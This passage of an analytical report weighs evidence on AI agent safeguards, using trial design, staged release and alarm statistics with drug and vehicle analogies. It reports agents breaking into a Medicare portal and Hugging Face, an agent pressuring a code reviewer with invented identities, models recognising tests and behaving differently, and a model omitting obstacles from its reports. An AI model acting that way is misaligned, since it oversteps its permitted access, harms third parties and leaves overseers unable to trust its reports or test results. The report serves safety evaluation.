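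Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The classifier also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic didn't present this as a target trial emulation, but laying it out as one makes the weak points easier to see:

| Part | A suitable target trial | Anthropic's comparison | Departure |
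|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | all sessions of users who could use either mode | flagged sessions from opted-in accounts | flagging happens after the session starts |
| Strategies | start with approval prompts or with the classifier | the mode that the session went through | no account of sessions that changed mode |
| Assignment | random | users chose | confounding |
| Follow-up | from the first action until a month after the session | the session | may miss losses that appear later |
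| Outcome | severe unrequested harm, judged without knowing the mode | a model's grades | unknown grading errors |
| Causal contrast | difference in harm among all assigned sessions | difference in harm among flagged sessions | a different quantity |
| Analysis | compare groups as assigned, allowing for repeated use by the same people | two percentages | no counts, intervals or adjustment |

The classifier was optional at the time, so confounding could bias the comparison towards either mode, depending on whether cautious or less cautious users adopted it first. Anthropic says one customer, the payroll company Gusto, chose it because constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass the checks. If such users also gave their agents riskier work, the figures may understate how well the classifier works. Anthropic also says the classifier lets agents work for longer without interruption, and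 more can go wrong in a longer session.

Using a model as the grader would distort the comparison only slightly if it made the same mistakes in both groups. But the session record may show which mode was on, for example through a message that the classifier blocked something, and this could lead the model to grade the two groups differently. Removing those messages and grading the sessions again would test for this.

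The uncertainty in the difference of 3.9 percentage points also depends on the number of flagged sessions per mode, which is missing. With 1,000 sessions per mode, the confidence interval would be about 2.1 to 5.7 points. With 100 per mode, it would be about −1.7 to 9.5 points, so chance could explain the whole difference.

### How flagging could reverse the result

Flagging is the most serious departure because it can reverse the result even if the grading is perfect and users are identical. Hernán and Robins warn against eligibility rules that depend on anything after the start, since the treatment may affect it. Here, the classifier could well affect which sessions get flagged. For instance, if a blocked command triggers a review, the classifier will add many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, which will lower its percentage of bad outcomes.

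Anthropic doesn't say how often sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose that there were 10,000 sessions in each, and that classifier sessions were flagged three times as often:

| Invented counts | Manual approval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged sessions with severe harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Expected severe harms | 6.3 | 7.2 |

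Anthropic's percentages are unchanged, but the classifier now has more severe harms per 10,000 sessions. Leaving aside harm in unflagged sessions, the classifier does worse overall if the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times (6.3 / 2.4) as often as manual ones. If the pipeline flags both equally often, the classifier has 62% fewer severe harms, and its advantage is larger if its sessions are flagged less often. Anthropic could settle this point by publishing the two flagging rates.

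Harm in unflagged sessions is harder to estimate because there are so many of them. In the example, 9,900 manual sessions went unflagged. If reviewers checked a random 3,000 of those and found no severe harm, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 under the 3/n rule. That would mean about 10 more severe harms, which is more than the 6.3 in the flagged sessions. A company would have to review tens of thousands of unflagged sessions, or test its pipeline on known cases to show that it rarely misses severe harm.

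The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are therefore reasonable evidence that severe harm was a smaller share of what the pipeline flagged when the classifier was in use, but they are not an estimate of how much harm the classifier prevents.

### The change of default on 14 August

A better comparison may be possible because Anthropic changed the default for some customers before others. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started with the classifier on. On the Enterprise plan, the Claude API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, people still had to turn it on. The design below is a suggestion, and Anthropic hasn't said it plans to use it.

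The analyst would treat the change as a natural experiment, in which an outside event does part of the work of random assignment. Customers would be grouped by their plan, whatever mode they went on to use, much as in an intention-to-treat analysis. The estimate is a difference in differences:

effect of the new default = (change in harm on plans that got it) − (change in harm on plans that didn't)

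With invented figures for serious losses per 10,000 accounts:

| | July | 14 August to 13 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with the new default | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Plans without it | 80 | 70 | −10 |

The new default would have prevented 20 losses per 10,000 accounts. The plans can start with different levels of harm because the calculation uses only the changes. Subtracting the second change also removes the effect of improvements that affected everyone, such as a safer model. A simple before-and-after study like the surgical checklist pilot can't remove that effect.

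Not everyone on the affected plans would have moved to the classifier. Suppose the share of accounts working mainly with it rose by 45 percentage points on those plans and by 5 points on the others. The new default then moved about 40% of accounts, and the effect on those accounts was 20 / 0.40, or 50 fewer losses per 10,000. This division assumes that the default affected losses only by changing people's mode and that it didn't drive anyone away from the classifier.

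As a target trial, the design would include accounts that were active in July and had no pinned default, since the change didn't affect people who had pinned one. Time zero would be 14 August for everyone, because starting follow-up when each person first used the classifier would bring back the biases described above. The analyst should use each account's plan and settings from July, because Anthropic announced the change on 7 August and some people may have reacted before 14 August. The analyst should also estimate effects separately for accounts that had manual approval in July and those that bypassed every check, since the classifier might harm the first group and help the second.

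Harm per account is a better outcome than harm per session, because the classifier may change how many sessions people start and how long those sessions last. If people give their agents more work, the extra losses will be counted as an effect of the classifier. Counting them is right for judging the total effect of the default, but a company could also report losses per completed task.

Several things would make the result invalid or hard to interpret:

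- **Different trends.** Large organisations on the Enterprise plan may have been improving faster or more slowly than individual users anyway. If the two sets of plans had already moved apart between April and July, the calculation can't be trusted.
- **Other changes at the same time.** On 7 August Anthropic also stopped charging the Pro, Max and Team plans for the classifier's extra processing. The estimate would include the effect of that change, and of any new model or feature that reached one set of plans first.
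- **Adoption on the other plans.** Enterprise administrators could make the classifier the default themselves. If many did, the difference between the groups would shrink, and if they did so after an accident, it could also be biased.
- **Unequal records.** Anthropic may see little of what happens in sessions that run through other companies' clouds, and customers on different plans may not opt in to data use equally often. Any change in flagging would also look like a change in harm, so both groups need the same random sampling and the same graders.

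The groups also have to be large. With the invented rates above, the analyst would need about 62,000 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if the two months count as independent. At 50 sessions per account per month, that is about 12 million sessions across both groups and both months. People couldn't read them all, so the study would need to use automatic screening, with human checks on both flagged and unflagged sessions, or measure a more common outcome, such as near misses.

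Time is also limited, because Anthropic said in August that it planned to switch the remaining customers within about a month. On 22 October it said that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations. A late switch would leave more time for the first comparison and allow a second one. If the classifier reduces losses, losses on the Enterprise plan should fall after it switches, relative to those on the plans that changed in August.

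## Field monitoring and staged release

The comparisons in the last section use months of past records to estimate how much a safeguard helps. A company also has to notice a failing safeguard early enough to withdraw it. Regulators of drugs and cars rely on this kind of field monitoring because no test before approval is large enough to reveal every rare harm.

### Adverse-event reports and Sentinel

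The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns about the harms of approved drugs partly by waiting for reports. Doctors and patients can send one whenever they suspect that a drug injured someone. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and the label doesn't mention it.

In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir estimated a median underreporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so they don't give an injury rate. At that level of underreporting, 60 reports might mean 1,000 injuries, but those could be among 10,000 patients or a million. If press coverage doubles the share of injuries that doctors report, the FDA will receive 120 reports even though the drug is no more dangerous.

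Analysts partly get around the missing denominator with the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the event) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

If liver failure appears in 4% of the reports on a new drug and 0.2% of the reports on other drugs, the ratio is 20, and someone should investigate. This comparison works best for injuries that are rare without the drug.

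The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which went on sale in the US in 1999, caused heart attacks. A large trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with the older painkiller naproxen, but its manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. By then, around 20 million Americans had used it. Voluntary reports did little to settle the question because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one more has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

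In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build an active surveillance system, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they run it and return summary results. The records include people who took a drug without harm, so the FDA can compare rates of harm.

The blood thinner dabigatran illustrates the difference. After the FDA approved it in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. When it checked insurance records through Sentinel's pilot version, it found less bleeding among new dabigatran patients than among new patients on warfarin, the older drug. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding on an unfamiliar drug. But this first analysis didn't fully adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of Medicare records did, and found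 less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut. Knowing how many patients took each drug therefore doesn't remove confounding. Sentinel also misses harm that doesn't lead to a medical record, and the FDA uses it mostly to check existing suspicions.

### Crash reports without mileage

Crash reporting for automated vehicles in the US resembles the FDA's reports more than Sentinel. Since 2021, a Standing General Order has required named companies to report crashes to NHTSA. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline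 also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and companies must report most lesser crashes monthly. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per day for a late or untruthful report.

The reporting period starts when the company receives any information about a crash, including a news story or an unverified complaint, so a company can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. But companies can only report crashes they hear about, so a carmaker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor whose cars transmit none, even if its own cars are safer.

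In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it is for now and plans to make it a permanent regulation. The agency declined to add total mileage or near misses, calling the order an "early-warning mechanism" that isn't designed for comparing technologies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Comparing report counts could be misleading because NHTSA expects about 3,704 five-day reports a year on partial automation and 2,810 on driverless systems, even though millions of private cars have partial automation and driverless cars number in the thousands.

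The order also doesn't cover harm that occurs without a collision. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some had blocked ambulances. If a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance, a patient could die without any crash report being filed.

### In-service monitoring in the UN rules

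On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems that require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting on their cars after release, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers also need a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). The rules rely more on these duties and on safety management than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report from GlobalAutoRegs.

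The regulation isn't in force yet. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries in the agreement have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. A companion text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), contains a similar monitoring framework for countries outside that approval system, such as the US, but they would have to write it into their own law.

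Continuous monitoring could catch problems like the one with the ambulances, though this depends on which events manufacturers have to count. It also means the company with the most to lose from a bad result is the first to judge it, and the Cruise case shows why that is a risk.

### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was expanding in stages. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public, and in August 2023 the state allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

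Pulling over after a crash is usually a safety measure, but here it caused further injuries. An agent safeguard can also cause harm. For instance, blocking the second half of a database change after the first half has gone through could leave the records in a worse state than either letting the change finish or stopping it at the start.

When Cruise's staff met regulators, they played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that the staff had intended the video to show the dragging without explanation, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless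 operation nationwide two days later. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The dragging alone might have led to a suspension. But a regulator that lets a company expand in steps relies on the company's account of how the last step went, and after October California had little reason to believe Cruise's account.

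Regulators still grant permission in stages. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA exempted Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox from eight vehicle standards in July 2026, on terms that let the agency expand the authorised operations as the technology matures. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year for two years.

### Releasing a safeguard in stages

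A company could release a new action classifier in three stages:

1. Run it silently. The classifier judges every action and records its verdict but blocks nothing, and users keep whatever safeguard they already have.
2. Turn it on for a small, randomly chosen share of users, such as 5%.
3. Expand to 25% and then to everyone, as long as harm stays below a limit that the company set before the release.

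In the silent stage, reviewers can measure false alarms on real work with little effort. If the classifier would have blocked 40 of 10,000 actions, they can read all 40 and decide which blocks would have been right. Finding misses takes more effort, because reviewers also have to search a sample of the 9,960 actions it would have allowed.

A silent classifier can't show how agents or users react to a block. The agent may try a different command, or an annoyed user may switch the classifier off. Those effects first appear in the second stage, so a good silent run isn't enough to justify a release to everyone. Choosing the first users at random also gives the company a fair comparison group.

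Setting the limit should include deciding who can stop the release and what users will have instead if that happens. Otherwise, the people who built the classifier will decide how much harm is too much just as their own launch is at risk.

### A rule for raising the alarm

Checking each week's incidents separately is a weak test, because a moderate increase may never make any single week look unusual. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess from week to week instead. The version for rare events assumes that weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, as the earlier calculation of crash-free miles did. It needs four inputs:

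- x, the number of serious incidents this week
- m, the number expected this week at the acceptable rate
- r, the increase the company wants to detect (2 for a doubling)
- h, the level that triggers an alarm

The running total S starts at zero, and each week the company updates it:

new S = max(0, old S + x − k), where k = m(r − 1) / ln r

The allowance k lies between the acceptable and unacceptable counts, so S tends to stay near zero while the rate is acceptable and to climb if the rate has doubled.

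Take a stage with 10,000 sessions a week and an acceptable rate of 2 serious incidents per 10,000 sessions. Then m = 2, and for a doubling k = 2 / 0.693 = 2.89. Rounding k up to 3 keeps the arithmetic simple. With h = 5 and some invented counts:

| Week | Incidents (x) | Old S + x − 3 | New S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
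| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 (alarm) |

In week 7 the company would stop expanding, return these users to their old safeguard and investigate, because the last four weeks had 17 incidents, compared with an expected 8. No single week stood out, since even at the acceptable rate, about one week in 19 would have 5 or more incidents.

With these settings, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 190 weeks on average and detect a doubling after about 5 weeks. A rule that raised the alarm at 7 incidents in one week would give false alarms about as rarely (once in 220 weeks) but take 9 weeks to detect a doubling. A lower h would detect problems sooner but produce more false alarms. If the number of sessions changes, m and k change in proportion.

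In a smaller release stage, with 1,000 sessions a week instead of 10,000, the chart would take roughly a year to detect the same doubling. A company that wants to expand within a month would therefore need to count near misses as well. The company also needs a separate rule for a single disaster.

If the company misses incidents, the chart can fail to show a real increase. Suppose the company finds only half of the incidents but sets m as if it found them all. When the true rate doubles from 2 to 4 a week, it will count about 2, which is the number it expects. Late discovery also makes recent weeks look better than they were. The company can reduce these problems by using the silent stage to set m, with the same reviewers and the same delay before counting.

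An alarm doesn't show that the safeguard caused the increase, because a new model or a change in users' work could have the same effect. To find out whether the safeguard was the cause, the company needs to compare people who got it with people who didn't, as in the last section.

### What agent monitoring should record

The chart uses only incidents and sessions. To find out what went wrong, a company needs more detailed records:

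| What to record | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Actions attempted, including unchecked ones | the denominator for other rates, and coverage | which actions were dangerous |
| Actions blocked | false alarms, after someone reviews a sample | misses |
| Blocks that a user overrode | false alarms, or people ignoring good advice | which of the two it was |
| Actions that someone later reversed | possible misses | harm that nobody could undo |
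| Sessions with the safeguard off | how much work has no protection | why people switched it off |

Reversals are useful to count because software can often detect them automatically, such as when an engineer restores a deleted file or cancels a leaked password. But this count misses the worst cases, because nobody can restore a deleted database that had no backup. The company needs another way to count those cases, such as user reports, though many users won't file one.

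Much less field data has been published on agent safeguards. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of one team's session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto included a block by the classifier, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce the same figure. At Anthropic's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶), assuming false alarms are independent across actions.

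A Gusto engineer also told Vorwerck that when he works on live infrastructure, he switches out of the classifier's mode and checks each action by hand. Records from classifier sessions will therefore leave out some of his riskiest work.

The agent shouldn't be able to change these records. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend that security benchmarks monitor an agent's tool use and file access from outside its environment, and the same precaution makes sense in the field. They also warn that fixed benchmarks become outdated as software changes and models learn from published answers. To help keep its tests current, a company can regularly add new misses found in the field records.

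### Access to the Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows how long both detection and notice can take. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructed the events from government emails and text messages:

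| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | agent gains access | 0 |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |

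The agent read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. OpenAI found the incident only when it searched billions of past evaluation and training runs. Its message then went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

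The largest delay was in detection. Government systems missed the access, as OpenAI did, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The newspaper describes him as "deeply disappointed" by OpenAI's delay in notifying the government. That delay was at least 29 days, and the portal stayed open to the same attack throughout.

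A five-day deadline like the one for car crashes would have shortened only the second delay, because it runs from when a company learns of an incident. Counted from 12 August, it would have expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before the email. To shorten the first delay, which lasted 54 days, OpenAI would have had to detect the incident sooner by checking its agents' network activity while they were running, including agents it hadn't released.

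### Laws on AI incident reports

Some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but they target much greater harm than most agent accidents cause. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A deleted customer database would rarely qualify, and the Medicare access probably wouldn't either, on the facts published so far. New York's similar law, with a 72-hour deadline,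 takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A separate article sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but the main duties for those systems don't apply yet. A company that builds a coding agent on someone else's model may fall outside both rules.

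None of these laws requires a developer to report near misses in general, the number of sessions its agents ran, or how often users switched a safeguard off. Regulators will therefore lack the denominator they need to calculate incident rates, as the FDA did before Sentinel, and they will have fewer reports to work from. Australia may pass an AI safety law in 2027, and Information Age says the Medicare case has strengthened the government's argument for one.

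## Where the comparisons with medicine, driving and robotics fail

An AI agent may recognise that it is being tested, whereas a drug can't detect that the patient taking it is in a trial. A drug's chemistry also stays the same for decades, while an agent's developer may replace the underlying model within weeks. In addition, attackers may be looking for ways past the agent's safeguards. Such differences limit how far lessons from the older fields apply to AI agents, though most of the differences have at least a partial remedy.

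### Recognising a test

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching. An AI agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues studied this in GPT-5.2, alongside their forecasts of misbehaviour. They showed a separate copy of the model complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each record came from a test or real use. Other copies searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also looked for metagaming (reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work).

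| Source of the records | Labelled as a test | Remark about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Across all the traditional tests, including ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled simulated deployment as a test no more often than real use.

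These labels measure whether the detector can recognize a test when it has the whole record and is asked directly. Its success doesn't show that GPT-5.2 noticed the test while working, or acted differently because of it. In the tests for cheating, the detector labelled every run correctly, but only 1.2% of runs contained an explicit remark about an alignment test.

A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six openly available models on prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator. The difference helped separate test questions from real conversations in all six models. But its correlation with what the models wrote about being tested was below 0.19, and in four of the six it was no stronger than the correlation for a random signal.

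The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The figures for the previous model were 72% and 11%. A developer who counted only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

### Whether behaviour changes

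OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Some of the best evidence comes from its study with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that special training cut covert misbehaviour in tests from about 13% to 0.4%, but that recognising a test also made such misbehaviour less likely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers added test-aware remarks to the models' reasoning or removed them. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

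Other experiments found smaller effects. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In Opus 4.6, the same kind of suppression modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions but had little other effect. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post on the model's safety report, includes another possible explanation, which is that wondering whether a request is a test may also help the model spot misuse in real conversations. Suppressing the signal would then make the model look worse than it is in use. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects".

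*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between openly available models detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined the change in behaviour in depth in only one model.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models respected warnings during coding work and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

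The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this gap. When a model's reasoning identified the right purpose, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting planted instructions. That mistake would lead to failure because an agent that takes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has good reason to ignore it. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, so harder test cases could also explain some of the gap.

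OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on this test tended to do better in real use. Like some robot simulators, the test was still useful for comparing models, even though its success rates were too low.

The best available remedy is to build tests from real sessions and keep comparing the results with real use. Developers have to repeat this for each generation of models, because a newer model may detect that a setting is artificial when an older one did not.

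An agent that recognizes a test may change which dangerous actions it attempts. This is less of a problem when testing an action classifier, because a developer can give it recorded actions from real sessions, which contain no sign of a test. Recordings don't help when the developer wants to test the agent and the classifier together.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected when a car was running on rollers in a laboratory emissions test, and kept emissions low only during the test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts how researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in 2015, and the European Union later added on-road tests with portable equipment to its approval rules.

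The legal term for such software is a defeat device. Ferrara applies it to any AI system that meets three conditions:

- some feature of the input distinguishes tests from real use
- the system's behaviour depends on that feature, and nobody has disclosed this
- the system scores better in the test than in real use

By this definition, the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study had no defeat device for that test, since they scored worse in it.

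Volkswagen's engineers installed their software deliberately, whereas a model could learn to behave differently in tests without its developer knowing. Investigators could examine Volkswagen's code, but researchers can't yet read a model's internal workings nearly as reliably. However, the road measurements only compared the same cars in two settings, so they didn't depend on knowing how the software worked or who had installed it. The same kind of comparison is possible with agents. The university's independence also mattered. An agent developer usually holds both the test results and the records of real use, so someone outside the company should check the comparison.

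### Attackers who adapt

A table's friction doesn't change when a robot learns to push objects across it, but attackers can change their approach when a safeguard blocks them. A fixed test therefore measures how well the safeguard stops the attacks known when the test was written.

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of one kind of attack and 40% of another. If 95% of attacks are of the easier kind, it misses 3.9% overall (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%). If attackers then switch until 80% of attacks are of the harder kind, it misses 32.4% overall, even though its miss rate for each kind hasn't changed.

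Antibiotics are probably the closest medical equivalent. Bacteria that survive a drug multiply, so a drug that did well in its trials may fail years later. In 2007, US health officials stopped recommending fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics, for gonorrhoea because resistance had become too common. Doctors track resistance in recent samples and keep some drugs in reserve to manage it. But bacteria adapt by chance and selection, usually over years, while attackers can study a safeguard deliberately and tell others what works the same day.

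Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that computer security researchers kept using intrusion-detection data from the 1990s for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years. They suggest updating security tests the way statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index to reflect what people buy.

Testing only on the newest threats would make it impossible to compare this year's result with last year's. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest combining a stable set of tasks with a changing one. The stable set would show whether the safeguard had become worse, and the changing set would show whether new attacks could defeat it. AI systems could write the new tasks more cheaply than experts, but might miss the same problems as the system under test.

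Accidental harm is easier to test for than attacks, because an overeager agent doesn't study the classifier for weaknesses, though it may try another route after a block. Test results for accidental harm should therefore stay valid longer than those for attacks, at least until the model changes.

### Versions that change

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model behaved much like the older one in most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusals after finding that it had become easier to talk out of its safety rules. Results for the older model would have been a good guide to most of the newer one's behaviour,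 but not to these changes.

Driving software has the same problem, as Waymo found when an update led some of its cars to pass stopped school buses. Testing everything from scratch after each update would be slow and expensive.

As a compromise, the FDA lets the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new application. A company could adopt a similar plan for an agent safeguard. For instance, a small adjustment to the classifier's blocking threshold might require only rerunning the safeguard on recorded actions, while a new underlying model would require a new field comparison.

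Rerunning recorded actions is cheap, and it can detect small changes because both versions judge the same cases. Suppose that two versions of a classifier judge the same 500 dangerous actions:

| | New version blocked | New version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocked | 395 | 20 | 415 |
| Old version missed | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Total | 403 | 97 | 500 |

The miss rate rose from 17.0% to 19.4%. The versions disagreed on 28 actions, and the old one was right about 20 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If the company had instead tested each version on a separate 500 actions, a difference of 2.4 percentage points or more would occur by chance about a third of the time.

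This check works for a new classifier but not for a new agent, which may attempt dangerous actions that the old agent never tried.

### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, two tests of AI agents turned into security incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the agents had become focused on solving a cybersecurity test and tried to get information about it. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

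The other incident happened at AISI, which ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. The split of those runs between the models follows by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
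| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the most that the models could do. The agents didn't break out of their sandboxes, a point that Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also makes. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions (8%) is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would take such actions in ordinary use.

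Drug trials also put people at risk, but those people have agreed to take part, unlike the people AISI's agents targeted. Tests on public roads are a closer comparison, because Elaine Herzberg hadn't agreed to take part in Uber's test either.

AISI is now restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checking that tasks can be solved as intended. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue more generally that a test environment needs to be more secure than the system the agent is supposed to attack, and shouldn't rely on the agent's good behaviour.

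However, tighter containment can make a test less realistic and easier to recognise. AISI is unsure to what extent its agents thought they were in a fictional exercise. If they mistook real people for part of the exercise, recognising the test may have made them more dangerous.

Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. By that rule, a well-contained test with an imitation internet could show that a safeguard blocks certain actions there, but showing how well it works on the real internet would also require evidence that the imitation behaves similarly.

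### Faults that strike many users at once

One patient's bad reaction to a heart drug doesn't usually cause another's. Agent failures can be much more closely correlated, because thousands of companies may use the same model or classifier.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same classifier, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies will have one, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000. If all the failures come from a single fault that affects every company at once, the average is still 10 a year, but 99 years out of 100 will have none. A year without failures would then be very weak evidence of safety, however many companies took part.

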